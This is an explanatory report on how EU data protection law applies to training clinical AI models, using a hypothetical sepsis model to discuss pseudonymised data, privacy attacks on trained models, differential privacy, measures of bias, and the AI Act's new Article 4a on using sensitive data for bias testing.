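The CJEU rejected the EDPS's view that pseudonymised data are personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. Such data may be anonymous for a recipient that can neither undo the protective measures nor identify people in other ways, such as by comparing the data with other sources. The judges did not decide whether Deloitte was such a recipient, because the case concerned the SRB's duty to inform people. That duty depends on whether the data are personal for the controller at the time of collection. They were personal for the SRB, so it should have named Deloitte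 as a possible recipient.

The case arose under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the CJEU interprets its definitions the same way as the GDPR's. The European Commission has since proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, though the compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) leaves the definition unchanged.

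### What this means for a hospital that sends out coded records

Under the judgment and the EDPB's draft, the same coded file can have a different status depending on who receives it and why.

| The developer's position | For the hospital | For the developer |
|---|---|---|
| It analyses the records on the hospital's instructions, as a processor | Personal | Personal, because the hospital's ability to identify patients is decisive |
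| It works independently and has no realistic way to identify anyone | Personal | Anonymous |
| It works independently but can match the records with other data it can obtain | Personal | Personal |
| It is likely to pass the records to someone who may be able to identify patients | Personal | Personal |

The draft includes an example close to the second row, in which a hospital sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The EDPB says only that the institute should judge the data from its own perspective. It does not say that the data are anonymous, and detailed records may well not be.

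The ruling changes little for the hospital, which still needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception to prepare and send the records, and must still tell patients who may receive them. A developer benefits much more if it can show the data are anonymous in its hands, because the GDPR then does not apply to its own use of them.

The company in the sepsis project would find this hard to show because it works closely with three hospitals that hold the keys, and the EDPB treats such cooperation as a possible route to identification. The company is also a joint controller for the training. A party can have that role without seeing the data, so the company would share responsibility for the training even if it received only coded files.

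### How a trained model can leak its training data

Most trained models do not contain readable patient records, but some do. A nearest-neighbour model, for example, compares each new patient with stored records of earlier ones, so anyone who has the model also has those records. Other models can leak patient data in less obvious ways.

**Memorisation** happens when a model learns particular examples instead of the general pattern. A language model trained on doctors' letters, if given the opening of one of them, may continue it with the real patient's diagnosis. The risk is greater for text that appears many times in the training data, and for models that train too long on too few examples.

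**Membership inference** tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or much of it, and runs it through the model. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so unusually high confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. To judge what is unusually high, the attacker can train similar models with and without comparable records. If all the training patients came from an HIV clinic, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. For the sepsis model, it would reveal little more than a stay in one of three hospitals.

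**Reconstruction** recovers the training data themselves, at least approximately. An attacker may start with random noise and adjust it step by step until the model responds as it would to a real training image. This works much better when the attacker can see the model's internal calculations rather than only a risk score.

In *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on CT, MRI and X-ray datasets to produce synthetic scans. They then compared the synthetic scans with the real ones, using a second network they had trained to recognise copies even after small changes. They found that the generators had memorised about 37% of the patients' data, and that about 69% of the synthetic scans were copies of real ones. Larger datasets and smaller models reduced the copying, while longer training increased it.

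These figures are alarming for hospitals that want to publish synthetic scans as a safe substitute for real ones. They do not mean that a stranger could name 37% of the patients, because the researchers had the original scans to compare with, and a scan without a name identifies a patient only if someone can link it to other information. The results are also little evidence about a model that returns a single number, such as a sepsis risk, since it has far fewer ways to reproduce what it has learned.

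### When does a trained model count as anonymous?

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB this question in September 2024, along with others about AI and the GDPR. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued that December, states that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, even if its developers never intended it to reveal anything about the people in the data. Personal information may remain "absorbed" in the parameters.

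A trained model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about them directly from the model or obtain it, on purpose or by accident, by asking the model questions. As with datasets, the assessment covers all the means that anyone, including someone who was never supposed to have the model, is reasonably likely to use. A model may therefore pass when a hospital runs it on its own computers but fail once its developer publishes it for download.

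A model designed to reproduce personal data cannot count as anonymous. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model that imitates a particular person's voice.

The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documents. For the sepsis model, these could describe which data the partners removed before training, how they avoided overfitting (learning the training records too closely), and how well the model resisted membership inference and extraction attacks. Anonymity is much easier to show for a simple model with a few dozen parameters than for a language model trained on 200,000 sets of clinical notes.

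The opinion predates *EDPS v SRB* and is not fully consistent with it. The opinion requires a model to be safe against everyone who might realistically obtain it, while under the judgment, whether data are personal can depend on who holds them. Under the judgment's approach, a model could be personal data for a developer that still has the training records and anonymous for a hospital that can only query it. The 2026 draft partly connects the two by applying the no-inference criterion to AI models and synthetic data. Neither the opinion nor the draft binds the courts.

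### What happens if the training was unlawful?

Besides imposing a fine, a data protection authority can order the developer to erase some or all of the training data, and even the model. The measure must be proportionate, so the authority may consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected, and whether the developer could retrain the model lawfully instead. Countries can also have stricter rules. Italy's data protection code, for example, prohibits anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection law.

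How the original breach affects later use depends on whether the model still contains personal data and who uses it. If it does contain personal data and its developer continues to use it, the breach may make that use unlawful too, which authorities decide case by case. The breach counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interests.

A hospital that buys such a model must make its own reasonable checks. It should ask where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a breach. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must declare that it complies with EU data protection law. An authority may take the declaration into account, but the hospital cannot treat it as proof.

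If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. The authority can still penalise the training. The EDPB's position gives developers a good reason to make their models anonymous. It also means a company could take records without permission, pay the fine and keep a useful model, unless the authority orders the company to erase it.

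### Erasure and objection after training

If a patient changes her mind before training starts, the developer can easily leave her record out. The EDPB therefore suggests a waiting period between collecting the data and using them, and an opt-out that goes beyond the GDPR's ordinary right to object.

After a model has been trained, both the law and the technology limit the patient's ability to have her data erased. Article 17 of the GDPR gives her a right to erasure in certain situations, such as when the processing was unlawful or she has successfully objected to it. But researchers may refuse if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If she succeeds, the developer can delete her record from the training set so that future versions of the model will not learn from it, but this does not change the existing model. If that model is anonymous, she has no claim under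 data protection law to have it changed.

If the model does contain her data, the developer can train it again without her record, which is the most reliable method but can be very expensive for a large model. The developer can also prepare for erasure requests before training, by dividing the records into groups and training a separate part of the model on each, so that only one part has to be retrained. This saves time but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Other "unlearning" methods adjust the finished model to reduce the influence of one record, but it is hard to prove that nothing remains. Output filters stop the model from displaying certain information but do not remove it, and someone with direct access to the model can get around them.

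### Federated learning

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes, updates the model and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

In *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) used the method with 20 institutions around the world to train a model that predicted how much oxygen patients would need. Its average score on a standard measure of accuracy was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. This is a good argument for cooperation between hospitals, but the comparison does not show how a model trained on their pooled records would have performed.

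Federated learning greatly reduces how much raw data hospitals share, which helps with data minimisation and security. It does not make the data anonymous. The training still uses personal data inside each hospital, and an attacker who sees the parameter changes can sometimes reconstruct the images behind them, especially if a change is based on only a few patients. The finished model can also leak training data, like any other model. The hospitals need compatible record formats, their own computing power and staff to run the training, and the model may learn poorly if their patients differ a lot.

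### Synthetic data

A developer can also train a generator on real patient records and use it to create artificial ones. These should have the same general patterns as the real records, such as a rising pulse before sepsis, without describing any real person.

It is hard to make synthetic data both accurate and private. A generator that follows the real data very closely may copy them, as happened with the scans in Dar and colleagues' study. One that follows them less closely tends to lose rare diseases and unusual combinations of symptoms, which are often what a clinical model most needs to learn. Synthetic records are useful for testing software and teaching students, but a developer who trains a clinical model on them should still test it on real patients, and needs evidence before calling the records anonymous.

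### Differential privacy

Unlike federated learning and synthetic data, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much a model reveals about any one patient. It adds carefully measured random noise during training, which limits how much one patient's data can change the result.

Let D be a set of patient records and D′ the same set without one patient. M is the training procedure, including its noise, and S is any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

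P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. P stands for probability. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller values protect patients better. The number δ (delta) allows for a small failure of the guarantee. With 200,000 patients it should be far below 1 in 200,000, because otherwise a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's entire record could satisfy the definition.

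Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that an observer thinks a certain patient is as likely as not to be in the training data. The finished model is at most e¹, or about 2.72, times as likely to result from training with the patient's data as without them. Seeing the model can therefore raise the observer's odds that the patient was included from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, a probability of about 73%. An initial belief of 1% could rise to at most about 2.7%. These limits hold however much computing power or outside information the observer has.

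The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 8, the observer's belief could in theory rise from 50% to 99.97%, though real attacks usually achieve much less. The protection also depends on whether D and D′ differ by all of a patient's records or by only one hospital stay. If they differ by one stay, a patient with five stays has an effective ε of 5 instead of 1, and the observer's belief could rise to more than 99% instead of 73%.

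Differential privacy compares results with and without one person's data, much as the EDPB's suggested check for inference does. Neither prevents a model from learning general facts, such as that smoking causes cancer.

In practice, the developer calculates how each patient's record would change the model, caps each change at a fixed maximum, and adds noise to the total before updating the parameters. This makes the model less accurate, because the noise obscures weaker patterns and the cap limits what the model can learn from unusual patients.

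Early results in medical imaging were discouraging. In *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2021), Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues trained a network to find disease on chest X-rays. They measured the chance that the network would score a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. Adding privacy protection reduced this figure from 84% to about 50%, though the result is now mainly of historical interest.

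Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) did much better in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models for medical imaging*. They used more than 193,000 chest X-rays and a network already trained on a separate collection. With an ε of about 8, the same measure fell only from about 90% to 87%. The losses were larger for some difficult diagnoses, so the average may understate the loss for the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

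Developers can lose even less accuracy if they protect patients only against reconstruction. In *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with very large values of ε performed almost as well as unprotected ones, and reconstruction attacks still failed. Such values give practically no guarantee against membership inference. That may be acceptable for a general chest X-ray model, where membership reveals little, but not for one trained at an HIV clinic. The legal test is the likelihood of identification, not the size of ε, so a developer who chooses a large value would need to test the model against realistic attacks before claiming that it is anonymous.

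## How does bias get into clinical AI, and how is it measured?

A clinical model is biased if it works systematically worse for one group of patients than for another, or directs less care to one group for the same need. This bias can be unintentional, because a model that learns from records of past care also learns from their gaps and errors. Researchers established the main causes between 2019 and 2022, mostly using data from the United States and models that are now dated.

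### Groups missing from the training data

A model has little chance to learn what a disease looks like in patients who rarely appear in its training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested this with 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained networks to recognise 14 diseases using X-rays of men only, women only, or both in different proportions. They kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. They repeated the experiment 20 times and confirmed the pattern with a second dataset and two other network designs.

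Networks trained only on images from one sex were less accurate for the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the under-represented sex, average accuracy for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. A network trained on balanced data was about as accurate for each sex as a network trained on that sex alone.

In practice the effect of sex is probably smaller than in the experiment. The two datasets were about 56% and 60% male, much closer to balance than the mixtures that caused a loss. The finding is more worrying for groups that make up only a few per cent of a hospital's patients.

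### A label that stands in badly for need

The label is the outcome that a model learns to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed how much harm a badly chosen label can do. It examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs the next year, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most.

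Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. Patients with the same score went on to have similar costs whatever their race, so the algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. But at the score that placed patients in the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, because unequal access meant they received less care. If the algorithm had selected equally sick patients from both groups, the share of automatic places going to Black patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

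The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. European countries pay for health care differently, so the figures do not apply there, but European developers could easily make the same mistake. A referral, a scan or a prescription records the care someone received, so it understates the needs of people who have trouble getting care. The sepsis project would face this problem if its label were "treated for sepsis" and doctors had treated some groups later or less often than others.

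### Unequal diagnosis in the past

A diagnosis is a more direct label than cost, but doctors may have missed the disease more often in some groups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on three American collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They counted how often the networks classified ill patients as healthy.

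In the largest collection, the networks made this error more often for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Hispanic women fared worse than White women. The networks also declared healthy people ill less often in these groups, so they leaned towards finding these patients healthy and were not just less accurate. In one of the other collections, men and patients over 80 fared worst, although it contained few images of patients that old.

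The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, so a patient whose disease the radiologist had missed counted as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect that the networks learned and amplified existing underdiagnosis, which other researchers had documented in women, Black patients and poorer patients. They had no independent diagnoses to confirm this suspicion.

Testing a model against biased labels also hides the bias. Suppose a hospital's records show 100 sepsis cases in one group, but doctors missed another 50. A model that finds 80 of the recorded cases and none of the missed ones appears to catch 80% of cases but actually catches 53%.

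### Hidden signals and shortcuts

Developers cannot remove bias simply by leaving ethnicity out of the data. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), neural networks predicted patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, the networks scored 91% to 99% on chest X-rays from hospitals not included in the training data.

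Gichoya and colleagues could not find out how the networks identified patients' race from medical images. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave a score of only 55%, and predicting it from diagnoses gave at most 61%. The networks still did better than guessing on blurred and noisy images, and in most cases one ninth of an image was enough.

The ability may not extend to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes similar tests on ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, but race much less accurately, and the results did not transfer well between institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other differences between the groups of patients. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs?*, found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. This finding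 is more directly relevant to the sepsis project, because vital signs are among its model's main inputs.

A model that can recognise a patient's group may use it as a shortcut, a pattern that improves predictions on the training data but has no medical basis. For example, if the records understate disease in one group, the model can match the records more closely by predicting a lower risk for everyone in that group.

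In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in networks that detect disease on X-rays. They measured how well the networks' internal features revealed each patient's age, sex and race. Networks that held more of this information tended to differ more between groups in how often they missed disease, with gaps of up to 30 percentage points between age groups. This is a correlation, and a network may hold information about race without using it.

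### Newer evidence, including from Europe

Larger and more capable models still show these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluates a model trained on images and text. The share of ill patients it classified as healthy differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

Good average results can conceal differences between patient groups. In *One Size Fits None* (2025), an emergency triage model performed well overall but much worse for older patients in the two most urgent categories, red and orange. It also missed more patients in every category when their age was not recorded.

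There is less evidence from Europe. *BenchX* (2026) reports tests of cancer-detection models on Southern European data. A score that combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that were correct was notably lower for patients aged 41 to 60 and over 80, and lower for Turkish and Eastern European patients than for Asian ones. Some subgroup scores are exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests those groups were very small, so the ranking may not be reliable.

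Researchers cannot check many datasets for bias because the necessary patient details were not recorded. Yang and colleagues used six X-ray collections, but only two, both American, recorded race. The collection from Alicante, Spain, recorded age and sex but not race. Even age and sex can be missing. In *Detection and prioritization of COVID-19 infected patients from CXR images*, one institution's files lacked both for most patients. The GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, so European developers cannot simply start collecting it.

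### Language models and patients who differ in one detail

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case several times and changing only the patient's sex, ethnicity or income. In the largest such study, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that the models referred patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments much more often, even when there was no clinical need. Changing the instructions reduced the bias in 67% of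 cases for one model, GPT-4o, but did not eliminate it.

A newer study found almost no bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked 17 models to rate patients' pain and decide whether to give them opioids. The patients differed only in race and sex, which the researchers either stated or implied through a name. In the larger of their two experiments, no difference remained after they corrected for all 1,386 comparisons. When they corrected for each model separately, a few differences favouring Black patients remained.

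The models' pain ratings for different groups were equivalent to within one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results are less conclusive because the smaller experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings affected the responses far more than the patient's identity did. The same White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

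The two studies used different models and asked different questions, so both may be right. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which homelessness, psychiatric history and drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Developers may have trained newer models to be careful about race but paid less attention to other causes of prejudice. Both studies relied largely on American social categories, so they provide little evidence of how a model would treat Roma patients in Slovakia or patients of Turkish origin in Germany.

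Random variation complicates all such tests, because language models sometimes change their answers even when the patient stays the same. *Instability Floors* (2026) reports rates from 2.5% to 23.7%, depending on the model. In an earlier triage study by Young and Matthews, changing the patient's sex altered between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers from five commercial models. Chance alone can produce the lower figures in some models, so researchers should first measure how much answers vary on identical cases.

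Lowering a patient's triage priority can delay treatment, while raising it mainly uses up time and resources. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which tests models on children's emergency cases, therefore counts the two kinds of change separately.

### Four measures of performance

Comparing groups requires two measures besides sensitivity (the share of ill patients flagged) and specificity (the share of patients who are not ill and not flagged, out of all who are not ill). Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of sepsis, about 20 of them develop it. A model is calibrated for each group if predicted and actual risk match within every group.

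Suppose the sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in each of two groups of 1,000 patients, and sepsis is twice as common in the first group.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alarms (80% of those with sepsis) | 160 | 80 |
| Patients without sepsis | 800 | 900 |
| False alarms (10% of those without sepsis) | 80 | 90 |
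| All alarms | 240 | 170 |
| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |

The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but an alarm is right two times out of three in the first group and less than half the time in the second.

### Why the measures conflict

The difference follows from the formula for positive predictive value (PPV), in which p is the share of patients who have the disease:

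PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, only the disease prevalence, p, can differ, and a higher prevalence means a higher positive predictive value. The two groups can then have equal positive predictive values only if the disease is equally common in both or the model raises no false alarms.

A developer who wants the second group's predictive value to match the first group's 67%, without missing more cases, has to cut the second group's false alarms from 90 to 40. That raises its specificity to about 96%, against 90% in the first group, so the error rates are no longer equal. Calibration leads to a similar conflict. A calibrated model gives high scores to more people in the group with more disease, including some who never fall ill, so a single alarm threshold usually produces different error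 rates in the two groups.

The problem became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Loftus, Russell and colleagues recount in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) how the news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The manufacturer replied that its scores were calibrated. Mathematicians then proved that a tool cannot have both equal error rates and calibrated scores across groups except in special cases, such as perfect prediction.

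The same conflict appears in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study. The networks misclassified ill women as healthy more often than ill men, but women classified as healthy were less likely to be ill than men classified as healthy. The researchers attribute this reversal to different disease rates in women and men. Those rates may also partly explain the higher miss rate among ill women, because the researchers used one threshold for everyone, which tends to flag fewer people in a group with less disease.

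### Which measure suits which use

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) points out that whether a difference in performance is unfair depends partly on what the model is for. In screening and triage, sensitivity usually matters most, because a patient the model misses may wait longer or receive no further examination. Positive predictive value matters more when an alarm leads directly to a risky or unpleasant procedure, such as a biopsy. If this value is low in one group, more people in that group undergo the procedure unnecessarily.

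Calibration is most important when a doctor weighs a predicted risk against a treatment's side effects, or when a health system ranks patients for a limited number of places. The prediction must also be calibrated for the outcome that matters for the decision. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated for costs but not for illness.

A sepsis alert only prompts a nurse to examine the patient, so the hospitals should probably compare sensitivity first. They should still watch the predictive value, because nurses who see mostly false alarms in one group may start to take that group's alarms less seriously.

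The result also depends on how finely researchers divide the patients. Al Noman, Hashem and Paul (2026) stress this in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, a study of models that predict deaths in intensive care. A model may do well for women overall and for an ethnic minority overall, but badly for women in that minority. But finer groups contain fewer cases. In a group with ten sepsis cases, one more missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points.

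### Better data and better labels

More data from under-represented groups can improve results for them without worsening results for others, as Larrazabal and colleagues found with networks trained on balanced data. But collecting the data takes time and money, and some groups are too small to fill a training set. More data also does not correct bad labels. If doctors underdiagnosed a group of patients, adding more of those patients' records would reinforce the same error in the model.

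Choosing a better label for an algorithm to predict can greatly reduce bias. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several versions of the care-management algorithm on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illness. The version that predicted illness was less accurate at identifying high spending, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers also tested a label that combined health and costs, which reduced the bias by 84%.

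This is the most convincing correction in these studies because it removes the cause of the bias. It requires people who understand how the records were produced, and health data that a company with only insurance claims may not have.

### Reweighting, and what happens in a new hospital

Reweighting makes a smaller or worse-served group count for more during training, for example by using that group's records more often. A related method trains a second network to predict each patient's group from the model's internal features. It discourages the model from relying on demographic shortcuts by penalising it whenever the prediction is correct.

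Yang and colleagues compared these methods in 3,456 chest X-ray models. On data from the hospital that had supplied the training images, some methods closed large gaps between groups with little loss of overall accuracy. An ordinary model for detecting an enlarged heart, for instance, had a 20-percentage-point gap in the rate of missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults, and the corrected models nearly eliminated it. But in some tasks, the fairer models' calibration differed more between groups, and a smaller share of their alarms were correct.

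The improvements often did not carry over to new hospitals. The researchers tested the models on five outside collections, including the one from Alicante, and examined 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. In five of these combinations, models that were fairer at the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the link between fairness at the original hospital and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. In one example, an uncorrected model wrongly classified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate at the first hospital. At the second, the error rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for women but only 0.8 points higher for men.

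A hospital therefore cannot rely on a fairness test done elsewhere and needs to check the model on its own patients. On average, the models whose features revealed least about patients' demographics stayed fairest in new places. But developers should not always remove such information, because sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

### Group thresholds and levelling down

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and set a different alarm threshold for each group. If the sepsis model misses too many cases in one group, lowering that group's threshold will catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. This takes less work than retraining, but the software must know which group each patient belongs to. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that small groups provide too few cases to set a threshold accurately, and that the number of thresholds grows quickly when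 developers combine sex, age and ethnicity. Ethnic categories also have unclear boundaries, and people may describe themselves differently at different times.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can equalise either sensitivity or specificity, but often not both. To equalise both, the developer may have to make the model worse for the group it serves best. Suppose a model detects 90% of sepsis cases in men and 80% in women, and nobody knows how to improve it for women. The developer could lower the rate for men to 80% by randomly suppressing one in nine correct alarms. Among 200 men with sepsis, 20 more would go undetected, without helping any women.

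A correction can narrow the gap between patient groups by worsening results for the better-served group without improving them for the worse-served one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Yang and colleagues warn that methods that enforce equal error rates often cause it. Levelling down is very hard to justify in medicine, so a developer who reports a smaller gap should also report each group's results before and after the correction, to show whether the worse-served group gained.

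The objection is weaker when patients compete for limited places. In the American care programme, a fairer algorithm would have given some White patients' places to Black patients who were sicker.

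## May developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias?

To find out whether a sepsis model misses more cases among Roma patients, a developer has to know which patients are Roma. Ethnic origin is special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR, so the developer needs an exception to use it. A postcode can act as a proxy for ethnicity even in a model that does not use ethnicity, and van Bekkum (2024) explains in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* that a developer needs ethnicity data to detect this.

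Checking for bias by sex or age is legally easier. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that neither is special-category data. A developer who may already use the health records therefore needs no further exception to compare men with women.

According to van Bekkum, explicit consent was the only GDPR exception that sometimes suited bias testing before the AI Act. The other possible exceptions depended on an EU or national law, and he knew of no national law in Europe that allowed the use of sensitive data for this purpose.

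### Ethnicity is often missing from the records

Many European health systems do not record ethnicity. In France, the Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not be based on ethnic origin or race, although they may use objective facts such as a person's geographic origin. German hospitals do not routinely ask about ethnicity, and official statistics record whether people or their parents immigrated. Danish researchers can link health records to the countries where patients and their parents were born. They can learn from this that a family came from Turkey, but not whether it is Kurdish, and they cannot identify minorities who have lived in Denmark for generations.

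England is an exception because its hospitals ask patients for their ethnic group, though the entries are incomplete and less reliable for minorities. Other countries are reluctant to collect this data partly for historical reasons. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews.

### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 created an EU-wide exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to use special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception did not cover hospitals that only used such a system, or developers of systems outside the high-risk category. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), those developers had to either give up testing on sensitive characteristics or argue that their system was high-risk.

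Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it on 27 July and put Article 4a in its place. The new article covers more parties:

- Providers of high-risk systems, such as the company that sells the sepsis model, may use sensitive data to meet their duty under the AI Act to look for bias and correct it.
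- Deployers of high-risk systems, such as a hospital that runs the model, may do so if the bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models may do so on the same terms as those deployers.

Missed sepsis affects health. The article also singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. The sepsis model is one, because an alert leads to blood tests whose results feed into the next risk score.

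Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applies, so developers can use it now. The duty to examine medical devices for bias starts only in August 2028. Until then, the AI Act allows the sepsis company to test for ethnic bias but does not require it to. Article 4a never imposes this duty on deployers or on providers of systems that are not high-risk.

The GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, Article 9(2)(g), requires a supporting law, and Article 4a serves as that law. A developer still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes in *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act*. The hospitals and the company could probably rely on the same bases as for training. Once the duty to look for bias applies, the company might also be able to cite a legal obligation.

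### The six conditions

Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions, on top of the ordinary GDPR rules:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, cannot do the job effectively. The sepsis company would have to explain, for instance, why country of birth is not enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data, and the developer protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a recruiter who collects sensitive data to correct a bias and then uses them for something else. That would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR's purpose limitation.
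3. Only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data, and the developer documents their access. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests checking whether the logs capture every instance.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
5. The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
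6. The developer's GDPR records explain why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and why other data would not have worked.

The fourth condition is awkward in medicine, because patients would give their ethnicity to a hospital, but the company is the one that can correct the model. The article does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether a cloud host that stores the data for the company counts as one. The safest arrangement is for each hospital, as a deployer, to run the test and send the company only the error rates for each group, although these could still identify someone in a very small group.

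The fifth condition assumes that a developer fixes bias once. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises this assumption because AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, need continual checks. Clinical models also need them, because a model that is fair in one hospital may not be fair in the next, and an update can bring back an old bias. A developer who has deleted the ethnicity data would have to collect them again to repeat the checks.

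Separate alarm thresholds for ethnic groups are also hard to reconcile with deletion, because they require every new patient's ethnicity for as long as the hospital uses the software. Article 4a is much better suited to a test or a round of retraining.

### What the permission adds for a hospital

The three hospitals in the sepsis project already hold diagnoses and blood results, and the research exception may cover using those data in the project. Article 4a adds little for those data. Its main benefit is that the hospitals can add ethnicity to the same records for a bias test without finding a national law that allows it.

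But developers who are permitted to use sensitive data still have to obtain it. The hospitals would have to ask patients, who can decline, and could hardly trace all 200,000 people in the training set. Van Bekkum considers it unclear whether developers will manage to collect the data in practice. In France, it is also unclear how an EU permission fits with a constitutional limit on ethnic statistics.

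### Too narrow or too generous?

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 was looser than the final article. It replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported extending the permission to more developers, since an uncorrected bias may harm more people than testing for it does. However, they wanted strict necessity restored for everyone. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the possible harm was serious enough to justify using sensitive data. They also found it unclear whether the proposal created a duty or only an option.

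The legislators restored the strict necessity requirement and stated that the extension creates no duty. They limited it to certain kinds of harm but did not require the harm to be serious. The EDPB and EDPS had also asked for examples. The regulation's introductory text gives one, about tools that score applications for public permits and licences, but none from medicine.

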